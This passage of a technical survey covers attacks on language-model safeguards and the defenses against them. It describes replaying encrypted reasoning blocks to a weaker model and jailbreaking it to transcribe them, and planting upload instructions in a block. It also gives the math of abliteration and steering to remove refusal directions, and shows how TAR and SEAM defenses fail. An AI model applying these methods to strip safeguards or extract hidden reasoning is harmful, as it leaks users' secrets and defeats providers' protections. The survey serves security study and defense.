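But the tag also matches if someone sends an unchanged block twice, in another conversation, or from another account, because it only shows that the block hasn't been altered. The server can prevent reuse from another account by including the customer's account number in d, so that the tag matches only for that account.

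This kind of encryption doesn't hide the length of the text either. Green put a one-byte secret in a model's instructions and had the model reason much longer about a 1 bit than about a 0 bit. The sizes of the encrypted blocks revealed the bits, even though the visible answers revealed nothing about them.

### Blocks that worked for any session, user or model

Green reported in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted old blocks of encrypted reasoning in new sessions and in different accounts, probably because each company used a single key for all its customers. In one test, a model repeated a number that appeared only in the encrypted reasoning from another account. But models told to keep something secret usually still did so after a replay. OpenAI told Green that it couldn't reproduce the results, and Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might change its documentation.

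Panfilov and colleagues made extraction reliable by attaching a strong model's block to a request to a weaker model, then using a simple jailbreak to make the weaker model transcribe it. Providers train their most capable models not to disclose their reasoning, but cheaper models often have weaker defences. The strong model's training made no difference because the researchers never asked that model to disclose anything. Monitoring requests to the strong model wouldn't necessarily reveal the attempt either.

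They tested six models from each of three providers in July 2026:

| Provider | Which models could use which blocks | Weaker model that transcribed them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Any model could use any other's blocks, except that only Fable 5 could use Fable 5's | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| OpenAI | The three GPT-5.6 models could use one another's blocks and those of earlier models; earlier models could not use GPT-5.6's | GPT-5.6 Luna |
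| Google | Any model could use any other's blocks | Gemini Robotics 1.6 |

The exception for Fable 5 shows that a stateless API can keep one model's reasoning from the others. Providers had a reason to allow transfers, since a customer may want to switch to a cheaper model partway through a task without losing the reasoning so far.

Haiku 4.5 was easier to use than GPT-5.6 Luna. A single fixed prompt worked on Haiku 4.5, which also still accepted prefill, a feature Anthropic had removed from its 4.6 models (Willison, 2026). Using GPT-5.6 Luna took several different prompts, repeated attempts and ways around its safeguards against distillation. Better defences in the weaker model therefore made the attack harder but did not prevent it.

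### Where the protection failed

This attack fits the idea of a lower layer less neatly than fine-tuning or prefill does. NIST recommended encryption as a low-level protection against someone who reads a disk directly, and in this attack the encryption was not broken. The researchers had ordinary API access and never learned the key. The provider kept the key secret, but it decrypted any valid block no matter who submitted it and gave the text to whichever model that person chose.

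OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a real campaign in similar terms, reporting that people had been extracting protected reasoning from the company's models since early July. The operators manipulated interactions with the models; they "did not break our encryption" or get into a database. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, as Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

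Someone who replays a block moves sideways to another model, not down the stack described earlier, where the API sits above the weights. Yet the strong model's refusal to disclose its reasoning depended on an API rule about who could present a block and which model could read it. If "lower" means "what a safeguard depends on", this rule was the lower layer, even though it was ordinary server code near the top of the stack. Neither a stronger cipher nor more refusal training for the strong model would have helped.

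### How accurate the recovered text was

The researchers had no original text to compare with their transcriptions, so they compared lengths. Each model solved 120 programming problems from the competition site Codeforces, and the researchers divided the number of tokens in each transcription by the number of reasoning tokens the API reported billing. In a summary for the security company Snyk, Panfilov and colleagues report a median ratio of 1.00 for all three providers, with 82% to 89% of transcriptions within 5% of the original length. The transcriptions were about five times as long as the summaries that customers normally receive.

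Matching lengths don't prove that every word was correct, but a weak model that was making up the reasoning would be unlikely to match the length so often across 120 problems. The transcriptions also included passwords and personal details that were not in the request, which is hard to explain unless the model was reading the block. According to the paper, decoding 10,000 long blocks with Haiku 4.5 costs about $720.

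### Secrets in public transcripts

Developers often publish records of AI agents' work sessions without removing the encrypted blocks. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 of these sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code and models, and decoded 315,320 blocks. They recovered 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials. They used a language model for the labelling and deleted the secrets after counting them.

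Only 0.3% of blocks contained a leak, but long sessions have many blocks, and 4.9% of sessions had at least one leak. Some of the personal data was fictional, because benchmarks for agents often include an invented person's passport and payment card. Sessions from real users still yielded 62 API keys and 33 passwords, among other things.

Most of this information also appeared in the visible conversation, but 64 of the 704 private items found in the reasoning from real users' sessions (about 9%) did not. These cases are the most troubling because the person publishing the session could not have found the items by reading it. Some may have come from the model's memory of earlier conversations. Others may have come from a clean-up, since a model asked to remove secrets from a project often lists them in its reasoning first.

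### Harmful content behind a harmless answer

A model's reasoning can be unsafe even when its visible answer is safe. Panfilov and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to think about why some cars are easy to steal but to answer only with advice for manufacturers. The answer was harmless, but the decoded reasoning discussed particular cars and the weaknesses that thieves exploit. Struppek and colleagues had found the same pattern in open-weight reasoning models.

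If an output classifier checks only the visible answer, the hidden reasoning is safe to send only because it is encrypted. Once someone can decode a block, the provider has in effect delivered text that the classifier never checked. The classifier might still catch the text when the weaker model writes it out, if the provider filters that model as strictly. The car example was a single demonstration on a subject with plenty of public information, and the researchers did not measure how often this works or try it with more dangerous subjects.

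Researchers also showed that an encrypted block can carry instructions to someone else's model. They had o4-mini reason about a rule to upload copies of presentations to an outside server, then gave the encrypted block to GPT-5.6 Sol with an unrelated request for a script. The script did what the user wanted and also uploaded the file. The block's tag was valid because one of OpenAI's models had written the reasoning, but the tag didn't reveal that an attacker had chosen the subject of that reasoning. A user who resumes a published session could be attacked this way without seeing anything suspicious in the conversation.

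### Tying a block to its context

A provider can close the gap between users by adding the account to the associated data. Conversations are harder, because developers have good reasons to branch, shorten or otherwise edit them. Panfilov and colleagues propose linking each block only to its account, its session and the block before it. Leaving out the random values that they add for security, the associated data for block n + 1 would be

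dₙ₊₁ = H(user, session, H(rₙ)),

where H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, and rₙ is the reasoning in the previous block. A block taken on its own into a new session would then fail the check. Someone could still replay an entire conversation in order, but this takes more work and is easier to trace. Blocks that people have already published need a different remedy: the provider has to retire the old key, which also stops customers from resuming old sessions.

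Anthropic chose a stricter rule. Its notice to API customers, *Preserved thinking*, explains that editing the conversation before a thinking block (Anthropic's name for a block of encrypted reasoning) could get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning. The API now checks that the system prompt, the tools and all earlier messages are the same as when the model produced the block. If anything has changed, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to let the API drop the block and continue without it.

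The rules for models and accounts are less disruptive, because a block that fails them never causes an error. The API leaves the block out and the model answers without that reasoning. For example, according to Anthropic's technical documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*, Opus 5.5 can't read blocks from Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 can read them again if the customer switches back. Opus 4.8, Haiku 4.5 and other older models can still read one another's blocks, so protecting those blocks probably depends more on other measures, such as the classifiers Anthropic uses to detect distillation.

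Blocks from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 work only in the account that created them or in a linked one, such as another account in the same organisation. This protects people who accidentally publish a transcript. It also makes it harder for distillers to carry on from a new account after Anthropic bans the old one.

Anthropic introduced the conversation check in stages. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most distillation-related abuse from new accounts. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to everyone.

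#### The cost to developers

The check can now cause errors for honest developers whose software edits earlier parts of a conversation. An agent that works for hours may run out of space, so its software replaces old messages with a summary, a process called compaction. Other programs insert reminders or change the available tools partway through. Developers can avoid the errors by dropping the affected blocks, but the model may then have to redo its reasoning, which Anthropic warns can significantly increase the number of output tokens.

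Anthropic offers its own compaction service and a way to change tools without editing earlier messages, both in beta. Leaving the history unedited also lowers costs and response times, because the API can reuse more of its earlier computation. Removing a secret now takes more care. A developer who deletes a password from the history should also delete every thinking block after the password first appears, because any of them might repeat it.

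According to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, OpenAI also ties reasoning to the messages before it, but its API automatically drops the reasoning if a customer edits those messages. OpenAI's classifiers also check the text a model sends to outside tools for leaked reasoning. In the company's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra.

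### After the repair

All the providers acknowledged the report from Panfilov and colleagues, who could then no longer reproduce their attacks. But in October, *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* (Becker, 2026) described another route, through a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process. Researchers at the security company Xint had used the flaw to move reasoning between models, according to *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026). A provider therefore has to apply the same rule to every feature that stores or transforms reasoning.

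Even with a perfect rule, the original model can still read its own reasoning, because it needs the text to continue. Panfilov and colleagues call encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden" for this reason and recommend training models to refuse requests to transcribe it. Providers could also delete the reasoning after each turn, as some already offer to do, but the model would then have to continue without it.

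Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for customers to supervise the model. O'Shei objects that customers pay for these tokens and need to see them to notice when an agent is going wrong. The summaries can misrepresent the reasoning. On one competition problem, Opus 4.8's summary described a methodical solution, while the decoded reasoning began by recognising the problem and stating the correct answer. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers consider ending encryption for older models, so that more people can check how those models reason.

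## Activation steering and the removal of refusal inside the model

The attacks described so far go through a provider's interface. Someone who runs a model on their own machines can attack at a lower layer by changing the model's activations while it processes a request. They don't have to retrain the model, write the start of its answer or disguise the request. In many open-weight models, removing a single direction from the activations stops most refusals. Developers also change activations for harmless reasons, and two studies from 2026 show that this can weaken refusals by accident.

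### Directions in the residual stream

For every token, a language model keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Each network layer computes an update from the list and adds it back in. In Qwen2.5 14B, for example, the list has 5,120 numbers. The model computes its logits from the final list, so a change made partway through can affect which token comes next.

A list of numbers can also describe a point in space, and researchers have found that many concepts and behaviors correspond to directions in that space. To find such a direction, they run two sets of prompts that differ in the behavior of interest, average the residual stream h over each set, and subtract:

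v = (average of h with the behavior) − (average of h without it).

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, averaging (6, 7) for harmful requests and (3, 3) for harmless ones. The difference is v = (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives a direction of length 1, r = (0.6, 0.8).

Activation steering means adding a multiple of a vector like this while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv. A positive α strengthens the behavior and a negative one weakens it. It is also possible to remove a direction altogether by projection:

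h′ = h − (r · h) r.

Here r · h is the component of h along r. If r = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 5), the component is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Subtracting 7r, which is (4.2, 5.6), leaves (0.8, −0.6). Its component along r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so any later computation that relies on that component gets zero, whatever the request was. Adding 7r back restores (5, 5). Removing r eliminates one of the two dimensions in this example, but an activation with 5,120 dimensions would keep the other 5,119.

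### One direction behind many refusals

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this method to 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They compared activations on harmful and harmless instructions and found one direction in each model that controlled whether it refused.

Researchers found that removing the refusal direction from the residual stream largely stopped models from refusing harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The second result is important because removing the direction might only break something that refusals need. It is much harder to explain why adding it would make models refuse harmless requests unless the direction is closely connected to refusing.

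The models kept most of their abilities. The main exception was their performance on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids repeating popular misconceptions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in other models. Removing the refusal direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8 and Llama 3 8B's from 52.8 to 48.7.

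Arditi and colleagues also showed how to make the change permanent by editing the weights so that no part of the model could write anything along r. In the toy example, a layer that used to add (5, 5) to the residual stream would now add (0.8, −0.6). The result is an ordinary model file that anyone can share and run with standard software. This technique became known as abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration".

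Abliteration requires even fewer resources than the fine-tuning attacks. The attacker computes the refusal direction from the model's activations on prompts, so they don't need to write or collect harmful answers or train the model.

The method still works on newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applied it to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B by comparing prompts that each model refused with prompts that it answered. It found that adding and removing the direction had the expected effects. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar direction in models that fill in a whole answer over several passes instead of writing it from left to right.

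### Refusals that use several directions

Subtracting averages finds one direction, but there may be others. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for them with gradient descent, the method normally used to train a model's weights. They kept the weights fixed and adjusted the direction so that adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it made the model answer harmful ones while changing ordinary answers as little as possible.

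The search turned up whole regions of directions that control refusal. Each region is a cone, made up of every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

in which the vectors b are perpendicular to one another and no λ is negative. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Directions drawn from the larger cones were less reliable, and some had little effect on refusals. Bigger models seemed to support cones with more dimensions.

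Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other, because later network layers mix them. When the researchers removed one direction, a perpendicular one often became weaker in later layers. So they also looked for directions that hardly affected each other anywhere in the network, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together produced a higher attack success rate than removing the original single direction. This is good evidence that the model has more than one mechanism for refusing, and that an attacker can remove more than one.

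In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 kinds of request, including hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice, questions too vague to answer, and tasks that a language model can't do. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

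Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. On Gemma 2 9B, each one made the model refuse at least 92% of requests, harmful or not. The directions differed in the style of refusal they produced. Some led to moral objections, others to short expressions of confusion or reminders that the model isn't human.

Removing the directions gave a different result. The researchers tested each direction on a pool of requests the models normally refused, then tested one computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds.

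| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the 11 separate directions | 6.5% | 19.5% | 1.3% |
| Best of the 11 | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Direction from the mixture | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

*Share of refusals that turned into answers*

A direction from one kind of request usually did little to stop refusals of other kinds, while the mixed direction stopped most refusals in all three models. Joad and colleagues explain this with a shared core. When they broke the activations down into simpler features, they found a small set that was active in many kinds of refusal, and many others that were specific to one or a few kinds. Refusal therefore has a more complicated internal structure than a single direction, but this offers limited protection, because one well-chosen direction can still disable much of it.

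These models all have 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models with 70 billion or more, whose circuitry may be more redundant.

#### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model's chain of thought can also help sustain a refusal. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested this on an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. When they let the model reason without interference and steered it away from refusal only while it wrote the final answer, it complied with 39% of the requests. Compliance rose to 70% when they deleted the chain of thought and steered the answer, so the original reasoning had weakened the steering's effect.

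When they steered the model during both the reasoning and the answer, the rate rose to 94%. They then gave the reasoning written under steering to the unsteered model, which answered 48% of the requests, so the altered text alone produced about half of the effect.

Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more robust to changes in the activations alone. That is true when the reasoning stays fixed, but an attacker who runs the model has no reason to keep the reasoning fixed, so 94% is the more realistic figure. The experiment covered only one model.

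### Recognising harm without refusing

A model may still represent a request as harmful after its refusal direction is removed. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found signals for harmfulness and refusal at different places in the prompt. Activations at the last token of the user's instruction grouped mainly by whether the instruction was harmful, while those at the last token of the chat template, just before the answer, grouped by whether the model was going to refuse. When the model was about to answer a harmful request, its activations resembled those for harmless requests at the later token but not at the earlier one.

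To further distinguish harmfulness from refusal, the researchers took harmless instructions, added a question about whether the instruction could cause harm, and steered the model as it replied. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction did not change it.

The first result is strong evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgment. The second is more ambiguous, because a direction that promotes negative words would also produce "No". A reader raised a similar point under the researchers' summary on the forum LessWrong, also titled *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making the usual words of refusal more likely. This would fit the earlier finding that refusal training mostly changes the first few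 tokens of an answer.

The harmfulness signal is also more durable. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions hardly changed it, and that some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. Kwon's prefill experiments showed the same pattern. A provider can therefore read the harmfulness signal with a probe even after refusals have failed.

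### When harmless steering weakens refusals

Steering appeals to developers because they can make a model more helpful, change its tone or improve its formatting by adding a vector, without retraining it. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects safety when the developer means no harm and the attacker can only send messages.

The researchers tested two steering vectors on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. The compliance vector was meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests. It came from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a refusal and a helpful reply. The JSON vector came from 400 prompts, with and without an instruction to answer in JSON. Neither set contained a harmful request. The researchers used different prompts to check that the vectors worked.

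The compliance vector cut Gemma's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of Llama 2's answers that were valid JSON from 61% to 74%. The researchers then sent the models 400 plainly worded harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and judged the answers with its classifier. The compliance vector raised Llama 3's attack success rate from 2% to 38.5%. It offered little benefit in return, since Llama 3 had refused only 2% of harmless requests without it. The JSON vector raised Llama 2's rate from 0% to 11.5%, although formatting has no obvious connection to safety.

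Steering also made existing jailbreaks more effective. One automated method, which rewrites a request until the model answers, succeeded on 77% of requests against the original Llama 2, 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. The compliance vector also raised the success rates of two other methods, tested on 50 requests, from 10% to 20% and from 20% to 34%.

The measured effect of compliance steering depends on which automated judge scores the responses. On harmful requests from Sorry-Bench, steering lowered Llama 3's refusal rate from 25% to 11% according to one judge and from 86% to 30% according to another. Both judges also recorded declines for the other two models, but their refusal rates for Llama 3 before steering differed by 61 percentage points.

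#### Two explanations

Xiong and colleagues propose that steering mainly affects the start of the answer. They compared the predictions of steered and unsteered models at each token position, using the divergence measure Qi and colleagues had used to study refusal training. The difference was largest over the first few tokens and then quickly levelled off. A vector that favors helpful openings or an opening bracket makes "Sorry" less likely, and the model tends to continue the way it started. Steering of this kind resembles a weak prefill applied to every user.

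They also suggest that steering makes harmful requests look harmless inside the model. In a two-dimensional map of Llama 3's activations, about 60% of harmful requests moved to the harmless side of a dividing line when either vector was added. This evidence is weaker because the mapping method distorts distances, as the researchers acknowledge, and adding any vector would move the points. The shift doesn't show that the model no longer registers the harm.

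Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026; not the Li who compared fine-tuning attacks) offer a more precise explanation in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*: the vectors overlap with the refusal direction. Suppose the model in the two-number example refuses when the component along r is above 6. It refuses the request (5, 5), which has a component of 7. If a developer adds a formatting vector of (2, −4), whose component along r is 1.2 − 3.2 = −2, the total falls to 5 and the model answers.

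The researchers tested this with vectors for a range of traits, such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful requests, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and applied each vector at several strengths in both directions. They also combined steering with two simple jailbreaks, one forbidding the model to apologise or decline and the other telling it to begin with a set sentence.

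The most striking case was Qwen2.5 14B. Its attack success rate was 4% without steering, 42% with steering towards self-awareness, and 80% when the researchers added a simple jailbreak. But without a jailbreak, steering usually changed the rate by less than 15 percentage points, and the average change for this model across all traits and strengths was 3.3 points. With the set-sentence jailbreak, the average was 20.6 points. The jailbreak itself also accounted for part of the 80%. The largest increase from steering in the study was 57 points, which implies that the jailbreak alone worked at least 23% of the time.

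Some vectors lowered the attack success rate, including those that steered models towards opposing LGBTQ rights or coordinating with other AI systems. This would be hard to predict from the meaning of those traits. A vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicted its effect much better. In tests with the set-sentence jailbreak, the overlap accounted for 85% to 91% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B. Within the Qwen family, larger models were more sensitive to the overlap.

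To test whether the overlap was the cause, Li and colleagues removed the component along the refusal direction from each vector before adding it. In the toy example, (2, −4) becomes (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along r, and the model refuses as before. In the five larger models, this reduced the average change in attack success by only 15% to 25%, so the overlap causes some of the effect but not most of it. The researchers suggest that other refusal directions may be involved, as the work on cones would predict, or that later network layers may turn part of the vector back into something that affects refusal.

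Part of the loss of safety may come simply from disturbing the activations, whatever the vector is for. Xiong and colleagues cite an earlier study in which even random directions weakened safety.

### What text filters can still do

A text filter can't prevent steering or abliteration, because these methods change the model's activations or weights and leave the request untouched. An input classifier may still block an openly harmful request, but the model may now answer harmful requests that the classifier misses.

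An output classifier is more useful because the harmful content has to appear in the answer. Arditi and colleagues scored their altered models with Llama Guard 2, which reads only text, and it still flagged the harmful answers. A provider that steers its own model can therefore catch many of the resulting failures with an ordinary output filter.

Customers can't set activations through the ordinary APIs described earlier, so the risk for a hosted model comes mainly from vectors that the provider adds. Xiong and colleagues assumed that customers could neither see nor change these vectors. If a provider let customers supply their own, it would have the same problem as with fine-tuning data, because it could learn little about a vector's effect on refusals from its stated purpose. Measuring the vector's overlap with the refusal direction would be a sensible check, but the results of Li and colleagues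 suggest that a vector could pass and still do harm.

### Safer steering

Developers can make a steering vector safer by including refusals in the data used to build it. Xiong and colleagues built a version of the compliance vector from 50 harmless instructions paired with helpful replies and 50 harmful ones paired with refusals. On Llama 3 8B, the attack success rate for plain harmful requests was 36% with the original vector, 5% with the new one and 4% without steering. Under the automated jailbreak, the rates were 93%, 76% and 73%. With the new vector, the model refused only 1% of harmless requests, instead of 0%. But this was a preliminary test on one model, and the new vector only removed the extra risk from steering, so the model was still vulnerable to the jailbreak.

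Another option is to steer only some requests. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) describes a method that checks whether the activations on a prompt match a chosen condition, such as harmful content, and adds the vector only if they do. The researchers used it to make the model Hermes 2 Pro refuse harmful prompts while still answering harmless ones. Adding the same refusal vector on every prompt raised refusals of both kinds. A developer could use the same check to avoid adding a compliance vector on harmful requests, but this protection would be only as reliable as the check, and a jailbreak might get past both.

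Better steering methods can also help attackers. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for achieving a given amount of steering while disturbing other features as little as possible. It adds 0.9% to 4% overhead when running the model. At the same attack success rate, models steered this way scored up to 20% higher on tests of ability than models steered by simply adding a vector. The paper treats a higher attack success rate as a sign that steering worked, so the precision that protects a developer's product would also give an attacker a more capable model without refusals.

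Given these uncertainties, Xiong and colleagues recommend that developers treat a steering vector like a software patch and repeat their safety tests, including automated jailbreaks, whenever they change the vector, its strength or where they apply it. Retesting is the most dependable of the measures because developers don't need to know why a vector is harmful.

### Making refusal harder to remove

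Developers can also train a model so that its refusals depend less on one direction. DeepRefusal and Coalson and Hong's method, both described earlier, do this, but the trained models more often refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Spreading refusal over more directions makes a single removal less effective, but someone with the weights can look for the new directions too. Wollschläger and colleagues got better results in their experiments on cones as they removed more directions, which suggests that this defense has limits. The defender then has to make the search difficult, or entangle refusal with so much else that removing it ruins the model.

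*HARC* (2026) builds on the finding that models often recognise harm without refusing. It fine-tunes the model to tie the harmfulness and refusal directions together, both in the prompt and during the answer, so that the model refuses more reliably when it recognises harm. The summary of *HARC* reports better safety with no loss of general ability. However, the method is meant for attacks written into the prompt, and its developers explicitly exclude harmful fine-tuning and weight edits from its goals.

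## Safeguards built into open weights

Once a developer releases a model's weights, people can run the model without the developer's filters, and ordinary refusal training is easy to undo. For safeguards to survive the release, the developer has to build more durable ones into the weights or keep the model from learning dangerous things in the first place.

### Training against simulated attacks

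Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) is one of the best-known attempts to make safeguards survive retraining. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who could fine-tune the weights for about 500 steps but lacked a large share of the computing power used in the original training. An attacker with that much computing power could train a new model without safeguards.

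TAR starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. The software repeatedly copies the model, attacks the copy by fine-tuning it on harmful data, and measures how unsafe the copy has become. It then adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. If θ is the original's weights and A(θ) the weights after a simulated attack A, TAR minimises

λ₁ · E[L_safe(A(θ))] + λ₂ · L_keep(θ),

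where E is the average over different attacks and the two constants λ set the balance. The first term is large if the attacked copy is unsafe. The second preserves ordinary abilities. On harmless text x, it is the usual next-token loss plus the squared distance between the model's activations h and those of the starting model, θ₀:

L_keep(θ) = E[−log p(x; θ) + ‖h(x; θ) − h(x; θ₀)‖²].

The first term could reward the model for keeping the attacker's training loss high. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the loss spike in the first few steps of an attack, but the loss quickly fell again. They got better results by training the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next token of dangerous text. This eventually held back the simulated attacker throughout the attack.

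The researchers tested TAR on Llama 3 8B with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Random guessing scores 25%. Across 26 fine-tuning attacks, the model with TAR averaged 35.2% on the biology questions, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and 64.9% for an earlier method of removing knowledge. TAR also lowered the model's score on unrelated academic questions from 67.3% to 54.7%.

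TAR did much less to protect refusals. Jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model. The model's conversation quality also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 on a ten-point scale.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, using an automated search to try 40 configurations of each attack on each model. The search looked for the configuration that made the model most harmful while keeping at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 under at least one attack.

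The published TAR model only slightly reduced what an attacker could do, with a worst result 0.12 lower than that of the undefended Llama 3 8B. It was also much less useful to honest users. Even before any attack, it scored about 18% on the general knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the original. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

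Such defenses may still stop a weak attack. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 training steps with 2% harmful data, a carefully tuned version of another defense, Booster, reduced harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. It was largely ineffective against the full attack, and nothing prevents someone who has the weights from using that.

### Making harmful retraining damage the model

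*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes a different approach, called SEAM, which lets an attacker retrain the model but is designed to make the retraining ruin it.

Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_b the gradient on ordinary ones. An attacker's training step changes the weights from θ to θ − ηg_a, where η is the step size. For a small step, the loss on ordinary text changes by about

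−η (g_a · g_b).

Suppose g_a = (3, 4), g_b = (4, 3) and η = 0.01. The dot product of the gradients is 24, so a step towards harmful answers also lowers the ordinary loss by 0.24. If g_b were (−4, −3), the same step would raise the ordinary loss by 0.24, so training the model to give harmful answers would also make it worse at ordinary tasks.

SEAM trains the model to have opposing gradients by minimising

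L_unlearn + α · L_refuse + β · cos(g_a, g_b).

The cosine is −1 when the gradients point in opposite directions. L_unlearn is minus the logarithm of the loss on harmful answers, so minimising it makes those answers less likely. The attacker then needs more steps, each of which does further damage. L_refuse is the loss on refusals to the same requests. The constants α and β set the balance. Computing how the cosine changes with the weights would normally require second derivatives, which take far too much computation for a large model, so the researchers estimated them from gradients at slightly shifted weights.

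In tests on Llama 2 7B, SEAM lowered the average score on four general benchmarks only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%. Another test checked whether the protection extended to new subjects by training SEAM on seven categories of harmful content and attacking the model with data from seven others. Under the mildest attack, the harmfulness score was 11.7%, compared with 27.1% for the undefended model. Under the strongest attack, the score was zero, but the benchmark average fell to 26.6%. The undefended model reached 77.5% harmfulness under that attack and kept nearly all of its abilities.

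Wang and colleagues also tried some attacks meant to get around SEAM and found that it withstood them. They acknowledge that an attacker might find a way to optimise for one harmful task while preserving the model's other abilities. They did not test SEAM on very large models.

### Attacks that need no retraining

TAR and SEAM were both designed for attackers who fine-tune the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested both defenses against abliteration, which edits the refusal direction out of the weights, and against a generic prefill. They applied the defenses to Llama 3.1 8B and used a classifier to judge the answers to requests from three collections.

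| Requests and defense | No attack | Prefill | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, undefended | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| BeaverTails, SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| BeaverTails, TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| AdvBench, undefended | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvBench, SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| AdvBench, TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| HarmBench, undefended | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
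| HarmBench, SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
| HarmBench, TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

*Attack success rates*

SEAM offered almost no protection against abliteration. It trains a model so that the gradient steps of harmful fine-tuning damage the model, but abliteration involves no fine-tuning, so it does not trigger the damage.

These rates favor the attacker because of how the researchers counted success. They abliterated each of the model's 32 network layers separately, at three strengths, and counted a request as answered if any of the 96 resulting versions answered it. A randomly chosen version of the SEAM model answered only 4% or 5% of requests. But when the researchers first tested the versions on separate requests and kept the best ten, those ten together answered 70% of the requests from BeaverTails, 96% from AdvBench and 93% from HarmBench. After that initial test, an attacker could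 reach these rates by trying ten versions on each request instead of 96.

TAR looks stronger, but the paper's figures for it conflict. In the main comparison, the model answered 33% of HarmBench requests after abliteration. In the test of smaller searches, it answered 77% after what should be the same full search. The higher figure is more plausible because five random versions together answered 52% of the requests, and adding more versions cannot lower the total. TAR also seems to have made the model less safe before any attack, since the model answered 29% of HarmBench requests with TAR and 7% without it.

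Both defenses reduced the model's usefulness. Its score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 68.0% to 63.0% with SEAM and to 47.4% with TAR. Both defended versions also refused about 2.5% of harmless instructions, while the original refused almost none. Abliterating the defended models changed their MMLU scores by less than two points, so an attacker would lose little capability by doing so.

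#### Adding abliteration to the training

Kuo and colleagues propose a partial remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART. It works like TAR but simulates abliteration instead of fine-tuning. During training, the software finds the network layer where abliteration does the most harm and applies the edit there to get altered weights θ̃. It then minimises

−γ₁ log[ℓ(y⁻; θ̃)] + γ₂ ℓ(y⁺; θ),

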